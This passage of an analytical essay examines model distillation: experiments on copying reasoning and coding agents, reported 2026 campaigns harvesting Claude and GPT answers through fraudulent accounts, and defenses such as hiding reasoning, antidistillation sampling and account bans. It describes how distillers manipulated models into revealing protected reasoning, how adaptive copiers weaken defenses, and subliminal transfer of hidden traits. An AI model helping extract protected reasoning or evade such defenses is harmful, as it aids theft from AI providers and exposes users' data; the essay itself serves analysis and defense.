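
OpenAI concludes that protecting full traces limits how much ability a copier can get. But the student trained on summaries still reached about three-quarters of the final score of the student trained on full traces on ExploitBench, and about four-fifths on SEC-bench Pro. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between them by about a third on SEC-bench Pro, but the gap grew on ExploitBench.

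With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the result on ExploitBench reversed. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. The second student probably did worse because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. So the advantage of full traces may depend partly on a large token budget when the model is used.

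Javaheri and colleagues found a smaller difference in mathematics. They had a weak model expand the summaries into longer reasoning. After reinforcement learning, a student trained on this longer reasoning improved about as much as one trained on full traces. OpenAI trained its students on unexpanded summaries, used different kinds of tasks and applied only light reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could explain why the results disagree. A useful next experiment would be to train OpenAI's student on expanded summaries, with more reinforcement learning, and see whether it catches up with the student trained on full traces.

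### Coding agents

An agent may need dozens of commands to finish a task, and each command affects what it sees next. The student learns from situations the teacher got into, but when it does a task itself, it has to deal with its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance at each step of reaching a situation the teacher's examples don't cover, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps.

He and colleagues tested how much this matters with a 9-billion-weight Qwen student and a 27-billion-weight Qwen teacher. They used 5,000 training tasks and measured results on three versions of SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix problems in real software projects. One copy of the student trained on the teacher's trajectories. Two other copies worked on the tasks themselves while the teacher scored their tokens. For one of these, the teacher scored only the tokens the student wrote, and for the other,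 it scored the alternatives to which the student assigned the highest probabilities.

| Training | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 35.9% | 43.0% |
| Teacher's trajectories | 54.8% | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| Teacher scores the written tokens | 61.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% |
| Teacher scores likely alternatives | 60.5% | 39.4% | 45.8% |

Training on the teacher's trajectories lowered all three of the student's scores, while training with the teacher's scores raised them. He et al. kept trajectories in which the teacher had failed, to treat both methods alike, and they expect filtering to recover part of the loss. Someone copying a model would normally filter out these failures, so the experiment probably makes ordinary distillation look worse than it is.

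The on-policy method also worked between models from different companies. GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu, improved from 35.8% to 39.7% on SWE-bench Pro with a DeepSeek model as its teacher. But these gains are modest, and the 9-billion-weight student could already fix more than half of the Verified problems before distillation.

Filtering didn't clearly help in another small test. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment (its plan was fixed in advance) that trained an 8-billion-weight student only on verified trajectories from a 27-billion-weight teacher. The student solved an average of 23 out of 46 unseen tasks, compared with 20 for the untrained model. Counted by groups of related tasks, the student did better on 18, worse on 12 and the same on 16, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.18). But with only 46 tasks, the experiment could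 also have missed a real improvement of this size.

Yang, Tao and colleagues found larger gains with weaker starting models. They collected 8,100 successful trajectories from each of four teachers on the same tasks and used them to train Qwen students with 8 and 32 billion weights. They tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which measures how well agents do practical work by typing commands.

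| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Without training on a teacher's answers, the 32-billion-weight model would have scored only about 3.5%, so all four teachers helped it a lot. Surprisingly, the teacher that performed best as an agent produced the weakest students. DeepSeek's students did best, but even the larger one reached only about half of DeepSeek's own score.

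Yang, Tao and colleagues think the difference comes from how often the teachers inspect files and folders before acting. DeepSeek often listed a folder or read a file before changing it. Claude took fewer steps, perhaps because it could guess correctly what it would find. A weaker student that copies such guesses will often be wrong. Excluding DeepSeek's inspection steps from the training loss lowered the larger student's score from 20.6% to 13.8%. Excluding relevant inspections also did more harm than excluding the same number of random steps. The larger student scored 16.1% even when trained on 2,500 trajectories in which DeepSeek had failed, slightly better than when it was trained on Claude's successes.

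The comparison uses only tasks that all four teachers solved, so it excludes the difficult ones that only Claude could do. A competitor would probably value examples of those most. The experiment shows that a strong model's short solutions to easy tasks are poor training material, but Claude could still be the best teacher for harder tasks.

Students of a coding agent pick up its habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model trained on Claude's trajectories. The student used all the types of action that Claude used, but relied more heavily on a few of them. It shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use when it succeeded and 19.3% when it failed. This small difference is weak evidence that acting more like Claude made it more successful. A student can copy its teacher's habits, such as ChatGPT's lists and confident tone, without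 matching its ability.

### What passes unreliably

Broad knowledge is hard to copy because the examples have to cover so much of it. Gudibande and colleagues estimated that matching ChatGPT with a weak starting model would take a set of examples closer in size to the pretraining data. They also found that training on more conversations could make the students worse on other tests, possibly because the conversations were so different from the test questions.

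Rare skills can be missing from the training data. If a skill comes up in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, a random set of 8,100 examples has only about an 8% chance of including it. A copier who knows about the skill can ask for it directly and collect thousands of examples, but one who doesn't know it exists can't, like the programmer looking for the shop's secret voucher. The student may still learn some of the missing skill, because a language model's skills often overlap enough that learning one helps with another.

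A model's safeguards sometimes pass to the student. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text, partly because they had learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. But a copier who collects only correct solutions to programming problems will have few refusals in the training data. Even if the student learns to refuse, its owner can train it not to. So a company can't rely on its safeguards passing to a copy.

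Students can also acquire traits that people wouldn't find by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. Although the sequences contained no reference to cats, a student trained on them sometimes developed the same obsession. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model, when the teacher and student shared a base model.

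The cause of subliminal learning is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers could avoid the effect by training all the weights. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how its API trains them.

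A competitor who distills Claude or GPT usually starts from a different base model, so hidden traits of this kind are less likely to pass to the student. The risk is greater when a company trains a new version of its own model on an old version's answers, because the two may share a base model and filtering the answers wouldn't necessarily remove the trait.

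## What have the large distillation campaigns shown?

In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that outsiders were collecting their models' answers on a large scale, apparently to train competing models. The biggest campaign Anthropic has described involved more than 151 million exchanges, each a request to Claude and its response. There is fairly good evidence that several Chinese companies have trained on American models' answers, but it is much less certain how much this improved their own models.

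### Reports from early 2026

The accusations began in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*).

In February 2026, Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning and called it intellectual property theft. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised methods. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access these models.

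Anthropic gave more detail later that month. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and divided them among three Chinese developers:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censored versions of political answers |
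| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming agents and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

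To work out who was behind the requests, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods, timing and the technical data attached to each request. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and that data from other accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. Anthropic then released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

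These details make the accusations fairly convincing, but Anthropic didn't publish the records behind them. The company also competes with the developers it accused, and it used the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported.

Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train their own models on the output of leading American ones.

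### Larger campaigns in the summer

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks, as CyberScoop reports. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, notes that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of this kind. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher numbers:

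| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba may cover some of the same exchanges, so they shouldn't be added together. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and accused MiniMax of setting up its own reseller through a shell company.

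A single training example can span many exchanges, because an agent sends many requests during one task. If a task takes 50 requests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges in the February report would come to about 260,000 tasks. That is still 32 times as many as the 8,100 trajectories from each teacher that Yang, Tao and colleagues used to train their students.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning text it had already collected.

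Forwarding customers' requests gives a copier realistic prompts, which are hard to invent in large numbers. It also exposes the customers' data to another company. Anthropic found login details for a Russian government database in requests from DeepSeek, and it believes one Moonshot customer who sent surveillance data was probably connected to the Chinese military.

Several developers used Claude in other ways to help build their models. Alibaba had it work on reinforcement learning environments and internal software, while Zhipu had it write tasks, filter training data and judge answers. This work could improve a model even if none of Claude's answers ended up in its training data.

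OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, that outsiders had manipulated its models into reproducing reasoning traces that customers aren't supposed to see, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using a similar trick on Claude.

*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. That is an average of four prompts per user, which would make any single account look fairly ordinary. By July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI said people working for Moonshot were behind a central group of the accounts, but it gave no evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

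In July, Sokhansanj (2026) wrote in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that there was no evidence of distillers getting full hidden reasoning. Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that distillers had extracted some.

### What would 13 million answers cost?

The companies haven't said how long the answers were or what the developers paid for them. If each answer in MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens, the answers would total roughly 26 billion tokens.

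Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens and Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs $15. The answers from MiniMax's campaign would cost $1.3 million at the higher price and $390,000 at the lower one. Both models came out after the campaign, so these figures only show what the same number of tokens would cost from an expensive teacher and a cheaper one.

The length of the answers matters a great deal. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange:

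| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $15 per million | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26 billion | $390,000 | $1.3 million |
| 10,000 | 130 billion | $1.95 million | $6.5 million |
| 25,000 | 325 billion | $4.9 million | $16.3 million |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too high, because they apply the output price to every token. In a long programming task, many of the tokens are files and earlier messages that the customer sends to the model, and providers usually charge less for those. But the first row leaves out the cost of input.

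The developers may also have paid much less than the official price. Anthropic says that resellers used stolen credit cards and API keys, and American agencies say that teams of developers shared subscriptions. But a developer still has to pay staff to choose prompts, check the answers and train the student model.

DeepSeek said training its V3 model cost $5.6 million. The amount in the first row of the table is 7% to 23% of that. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, so the share of V3's full cost would be lower. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion or more in a year on reinforcement learning environments. Distillation can't replace all of that work, but even $16 million would be a small price for part of it.

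If each of the 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign used 2,000 output tokens, the output would cost $4.5 million at the lower price and $15.1 million at the higher one. A company of Alibaba's size can easily afford either, so price alone is unlikely to prevent distillation.

### Is distillation the core of these companies' strategy?

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI have made the strongest claim about how much distillation contributes. Their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", and say the Chinese government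 probably knew about it.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on September 9, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The White House had made a similar accusation against Moonshot in July over Kimi K3. Moonshot didn't respond to CyberScoop before CyberScoop published its article on the subject.

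The ministry is right that the technique is common. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, trains its models partly on the output of other companies' models, and that Nvidia's Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert thinks the problem with the Chinese campaigns is how the companies got access, such as by using false identities or extracting hidden reasoning.

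NSA, CISA and FBI base their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Their scale shows that the developers thought the answers were worth the trouble, which is some evidence that the answers were useful. But a company could collect a huge number of answers and still make most of its progress through its own research. To call distillation the core of the developers' strategy, we would need to know how good their models would have been without it.

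The advisory also has problems with its dates. It says that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on answers from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out later, so their answers can't have been used to train the original V3 or R1. The later models include Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, and GPT-5, released that August.

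DeepSeek later released updates with similar names, such as V3.2, so the agencies may have meant the whole V3 and R1 families. That would explain most of the list, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, after the period given in the advisory. The list of Moonshot's sources has a different problem, because it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download and use, so training on its answers wouldn't require a fake account.

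These mistakes don't prove that DeepSeek trained R1 without American models, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were already available. But this list isn't a reliable explanation of how R1 became so good.

The advisory also says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but Moonshot had less than seven weeks to do it, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Fable 5's answers could have helped in the last stages of training, but K3 must have gained most of its knowledge earlier, possibly with help from older Claude models.

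### The sceptics

Sokhansanj and Lambert both doubt that distillation explains the success of the leading Chinese models, and they point to DeepSeek. It was among China's strongest developers, yet Anthropic's February report attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it. Lambert thinks so few exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and were probably the work of a small team. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek might just have been doing what most AI companies do.

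This argument was reasonable in February but became weaker in September. At the rate Anthropic measured in July, DeepSeek would have made 150,000 requests in about four hours. The new count can't explain models that DeepSeek had finished before then. Anthropic can only count the exchanges it detects on its own service, so neither number shows how much DeepSeek used Claude through other routes or used OpenAI's and Google's models.

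Lambert did think the larger campaigns could noticeably improve a model. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with the 20 billion that Ai2 used to teach Olmo 3 by example after pretraining. But he warned that a stronger teacher sometimes makes a student worse, as it did in the experiments with coding agents, so much of the work comes after collecting the answers.

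Lambert doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve after pretraining, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Developers now use reinforcement learning for much of the training of their best models. The student model has to produce its own attempts, which takes a lot of computing power, and a teacher's answers can't replace them.

A researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills other models, makes a similar argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). In this account, a teacher's answers mostly help a model get started on hard problems, and reinforcement learning then produces the big improvements. DeepSeek showed early on that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to start from, though less efficiently.

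The Zyphra researcher also sees nothing special about learning from a stronger teacher. American developers pay human experts a lot to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers could hire experts too, but querying Claude is cheaper and easier. If that's right, losing access to Claude would raise their costs without stopping their progress.

In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, the two methods worked best together, which suggests that this argument goes too far. Distillation still matters even as reinforcement learning becomes more important. A developer may need less teacher data than before and still get more out of it.

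Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation significantly improved performance on programming, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no scores, so it's hard to tell how large the gains were or how good the student model was beforehand.

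On balance, I expect that distillation saved these companies time, especially with agents, where Claude was well ahead and good training examples were scarce. CNAS similarly warns that distillation helps China remain a fast follower. But a company can only follow quickly if it already has good researchers, plenty of computing power and a strong pretrained model, and distillation from Claude supplies none of these directly.

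### How far behind are the open models?

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models when it appeared. It scored within three points of Claude Fable 5, at a much lower cost per task, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Three days after K3 appeared, Alibaba introduced a preview of Qwen3.8-Max and claimed that only Fable 5 was better.

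The gap depends on the test. The three Chinese teacher models that Yang, Tao and colleagues used scored 13 to 30 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-Recreation, however, the system built on K3 beat the one built on Claude Opus 4.8.

Benchmark scores can also make a copy look closer to the original than it is. According to ASIS International, the White House said in an April memo that the models produced by distillation campaigns appear comparable to the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lambert, who is much less worried about distillation, also thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the leading models than they are.

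These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Distilling a model requires querying it, so a company that keeps its best model private for longer also delays distillation. The gap between Chinese models and the strongest American ones is therefore probably larger than public scores suggest.

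Even if we could measure the gap perfectly, we wouldn't know what caused it. K3 could be close to Fable 5 because Moonshot copied Claude well, because Moonshot's own research is very good, or both. A large gap wouldn't rule out distillation, since a weak student model can learn a lot and still remain far behind.

We also can't assume that a distilled model will always stay behind its teacher. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which he thinks learned a lot from the larger Opus models and at one point was ahead of the Opus model then on sale. Kevin Xu, an investor Lambert quotes, argues instead that companies that depend on distillation may never learn what they need to take the lead. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Xu, who visited most of China's leading AI developers, also objects to accusing the whole country of what some of them do.

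### Separating distillation from independent progress

People often take a model calling itself Claude as a sign of distillation. For example, ignacyr (2026) writes in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* that Kimi K3 identifies itself as Claude 15% of the time, but gives no source for the number. Even if the number is right, the model could have learned the name from the many conversations with Claude posted online.

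If Moonshot was forwarding some requests to Claude, as Anthropic says, another possible explanation is that some of the answers people took for K3's came from Claude. Researchers can rule this out by running K3's published weights on their own computers. The same precaution would be sensible for benchmark scores, which could otherwise credit a developer with another company's work.

Unusual mistakes would be better evidence. If Claude consistently gives the same odd wrong answer, and a new Chinese model repeats it while other models don't, the new model has probably trained on Claude's answers. Researchers would have to choose questions for which Claude's answers hadn't spread online. But this would only show that distillation happened, which most people in the debate already accept.

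A researcher could measure how much Claude's answers contributed by training two copies of one pretrained model with the same computing budget. One copy would be trained on Claude's answers, and the other on the best examples the developer could produce without an American model. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning. The difference in their scores on new tasks would be a direct estimate of the contribution. The main difficulty is that recent pretrained models have probably already been trained on a good deal of text written by Claude and GPT.

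Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to investigate such questions before Congress passes strict laws. It could test whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, and whether models that anyone can download would help a developer as much as Claude does. If a developer could get nearly the same result from an open model, cutting off access to Claude would achieve little.

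Outsiders could also compare a developer's progress on different skills. MiniMax's campaign concentrated on programming agents, so if its next model improved much more in programming than in subjects such as medicine, distillation would be one possible reason. But MiniMax might also have put most of its own effort into programming, and outsiders would need records of what else the company did to judge this.

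The two sides make different predictions about what would happen if American companies managed to block distillation. If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, progress should slow sharply. The Zyphra researcher expects no massive effect. Nobody has been able to test this so far, because the blocks haven't held. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Even a complete block might take months to show an effect, since developers can keep training on answers they have already saved.

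If Chinese developers kept progressing after distillation was successfully blocked, their progress could still depend on American work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list other ways Chinese developers benefit from that work, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly has a significant influence and is relatively easy to fix. They also argue that the current gap between Chinese and American models matters less than what would happen to it if American companies slowed down. A developer that depends on new American models would then slow down too, while one with strong research of its own could catch up.

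## Which defenses reduce copying, and what do they cost?

Anthropic and OpenAI have made it much harder to extract their models' hidden reasoning, but they haven't shown that this makes copies weaker. In tests, most other defenses had little effect or became much less effective against copiers who adapt.

### Revealing less

A provider can hide or summarize its model's reasoning, or stop returning token probabilities. Restricting these probabilities has made it far more expensive to recover a model's last layer, and it forces copiers to train on text alone. But customers also lose a signature in the probabilities that, as Finlayson and colleagues pointed out, could reveal that a provider had quietly replaced its model.

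*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defenses that change or shorten a model's answers. Qwen3-14B, the model to be copied, answered 10,000 prompts on mathematics, programming and general topics. Jiang applied each defense to the same saved answers, then trained a smaller Qwen model on each altered set. An AI judge scored the smaller models' conversation out of 10.

| Defense | Student's math | Student's code | Student's conversation | Teacher's math with the defense |
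|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Only removing the reasoning made a big difference, and only in mathematics. There the student did worse than before it was trained, apparently because it had learned to skip the steps of a calculation. Its programming didn't suffer, which Jiang suggests is because a finished program already contains the steps of the solution. The small improvements in code probably mean nothing, since the difference between 91.5% and 93.9% is only four problems out of 164.

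The teacher's score of 12.6% is odd because, in Jiang's setup, the defense removes the reasoning after the teacher has finished, so a customer should still get the right answer. The removal may have damaged many of the final answers, or the grader may have failed to read them. If the answers were damaged, the student trained on them, so its score of 31.4% exaggerates the benefit of hiding reasoning.

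In other ways, the experiment was easy for the defenses, because Jiang's copier asked each question only once and trained on every answer without checking it. But the teacher and student both came from the Qwen family, which may have made copying easier. Jiang also compared the defended students with an undefended student, but not with the model before training. If the teacher had little to teach this student, even a good defense would have had little to prevent.

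Companies usually show summaries of a model's reasoning instead of removing the reasoning completely. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models trained on summaries from leading commercial models still gained some ability. Student models also gained some ability in OpenAI's own experiment.

### Changing the answers

Paraphrasing did almost nothing to reduce copying in Jiang's experiment, even at its strongest setting. This isn't very surprising, since a correct solution in different words still shows the student how to solve the problem. Paraphrasing also damaged some of the teacher's programs, which made the output worse for customers.

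Deliberately wrong answers made the student model somewhat worse at conversation but hardly affected its mathematics or programming. They harmed customers much more. When the provider gave wrong answers to 30% of prompts, the math score of the teacher model, which customers use, fell by 18 percentage points, while the student's fell by about one.

Savani and colleagues proposed a more selective method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A model can usually continue a solution in several acceptable ways, so the provider tries to choose words that still lead the customer to the right answer but make poor training material.

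The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It also makes a second version of this model, with its weights moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a task such as mathematics. If the worse version is more likely to write a certain token, then training on that token would probably push a student in the same direction. The estimated harm of token *t* is

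*h*(*t*) = [ln *p*(*t*) in the worse version − ln *p*(*t*) in the stand-in] / *ε*,

where *ε* is the size of the change to the weights. The provider then multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by e^(*λh*(*t*)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A larger *λ* gives more protection but changes the answers more.

Here is an example with made-up numbers, in which the teacher is about to begin the next sentence of a solution:

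| Next word | Teacher's probability | *λh*(*t*) | Probability with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 60% | −0.5 | 32% |
| Then | 30% | 0.5 | 44% |
| Also | 10% | 1 | 24% |

The teacher model could reach the right answer after any of these words, but over hundreds of tokens, the small changes add up and make the text poor training data.

In his talk *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter, who worked on the method, gave an example in which the teacher solved 80% of the problems and the defense lowered the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. Most of the teacher's reasoning looked normal, but the teacher occasionally inserted computer codes while solving a problem about middle school students and their money.

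*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes worse cases, in which the final answer was right but the reasoning switched languages or contained meaningless fragments. Such reasoning would be of little use to a customer who wants to check the answer. The defense can also make the answers less accurate. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) put the trade-off at a 40% loss of accuracy for the student in exchange for a 20% loss for the teacher. Few companies would accept a 20% loss in a model that customers buy for its accuracy.

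### Tests against copiers who adapt

Savani and colleagues tested their defense against a copier who trained on whatever the teacher returned. Libon and colleagues repeated the test with a copier who first did some basic cleaning of the collected answers. The cleaning required no extra queries and no knowledge of the defense, but it raised the student's accuracy well above the original result.

Allouah and colleagues also let the copier adapt without making new queries. On two sets of mathematics problems, their student models' accuracy was roughly 50% higher than under the usual tests (for example, 45% instead of 30%). They consider this gain a lower bound, because a real copier could combine several methods.

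Libon and colleagues argue that developers who call a defense effective must state how many queries the copier can make, how many suitable prompts the copier has, and what the API accepts and returns. Otherwise a company might pay for a defense that works only against people who aren't trying very hard. The same requirement applies to Jiang's results, most of which were discouraging even against a naive copier.

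Both groups used small models and school or competition mathematics. These tests don't show how well such defenses would protect a coding agent, whose work includes commands and test results as well as written reasoning.

Adaptive tests also changed which defense looked best. Allouah and colleagues designed a faster alternative to antidistillation sampling, the leading existing defense. Their method avoids tokens to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than a small model does. On grade-school mathematics, the teacher took about 1.6 times as long to generate its answers with this method, compared with 2.9 times with antidistillation sampling. Antidistillation sampling seemed to protect much better in the usual tests, but its advantage shrank considerably once the students adapted.

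Newer methods are designed to keep the reasoning readable. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, 2026) removes sentences that strongly influence the model's answer but repeat information elsewhere in the text. Student models consistently learned less from the edited reasoning, including those from a different model family than the teacher. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the reasoning instead. Its protection held up when an older paraphrasing program rewrote the text, though a modern language model would be a much harder test.

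These methods would be most useful to a provider that wants to show customers full reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic already hide theirs, so they need these methods less. Libon and colleagues point out that the leaked code of Claude Code showed another way of altering output. In some sessions, Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of tools that didn't exist. A student model trained on records of these sessions might learn to use the fake tools, or Anthropic might recognize traces of them in another company's model. There don't seem to be any published results on how well this worked.

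### Limiting access

A provider can also try to keep copiers from collecting answers at all. It might ask for identity documents or company records before opening an account, which makes each fake account more expensive. But honest customers then have to hand over more personal information, and some may not have the right documents.

Classifiers can check requests as they arrive, but a single request for help with a program looks the same whether the customer wants working code or training data. A provider learns more by comparing many accounts. If hundreds of new accounts send similar prompts and share a payment method, they probably belong to one group. Companies can share these signs so that a group banned by one is easier for others to recognize. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports that OpenAI does this and has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts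 a week for distillation.

Anthropic reported in October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that its new measures had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The company called this early evidence. The data is hidden reasoning, according to the wording quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), and distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

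Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) explains how Anthropic achieved this reduction. A two-stage classifier screens for requests meant to recover protected reasoning. Anthropic also limits the reuse of saved reasoning across conversations, models and accounts. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after an extraction campaign began.

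The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, and it leaves out any extraction the company didn't notice. The count would also fall if distillers moved to another provider, which would help Anthropic but wouldn't necessarily make the distillers' models worse. Anthropic says it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past all the new measures together, and doesn't know how long the results will last.

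OpenAI attacked its own models to measure how often it could extract protected reasoning. For reasoning from earlier requests in a conversation, the average success rate fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, 日本時事新聞 reports. According to DoNews, the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and the tests used six AI models as attackers. OpenAI had trained the new model to resist such attacks, added classifiers and separated API sessions more strictly.

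The 16,000 suspicious prompts that OpenAI saw over two days in July would have produced 8,640 reasoning traces at a 54% success rate, but only 32 at 0.2%. The s1 researchers needed 1,000 traces to improve a model's mathematics. At the lower rate, a copier would need about 500,000 attempts to get that many, which would give OpenAI much more time to notice and ban the accounts.

But OpenAI chose the attacks in its test, and a well-funded group might find better ones. A success rate in a test also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's estimate of what real distillers took.

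### Less reasoning extracted, or a weaker student?

Neither company's figure measures how much worse the copiers' models became. A distiller who gets 99% less hidden reasoning can still collect ordinary answers, summaries and records of an agent's commands. OpenAI's student models learned a lot from summaries alone, so cutting extracted reasoning by 99% will weaken a student by far less than 99%.

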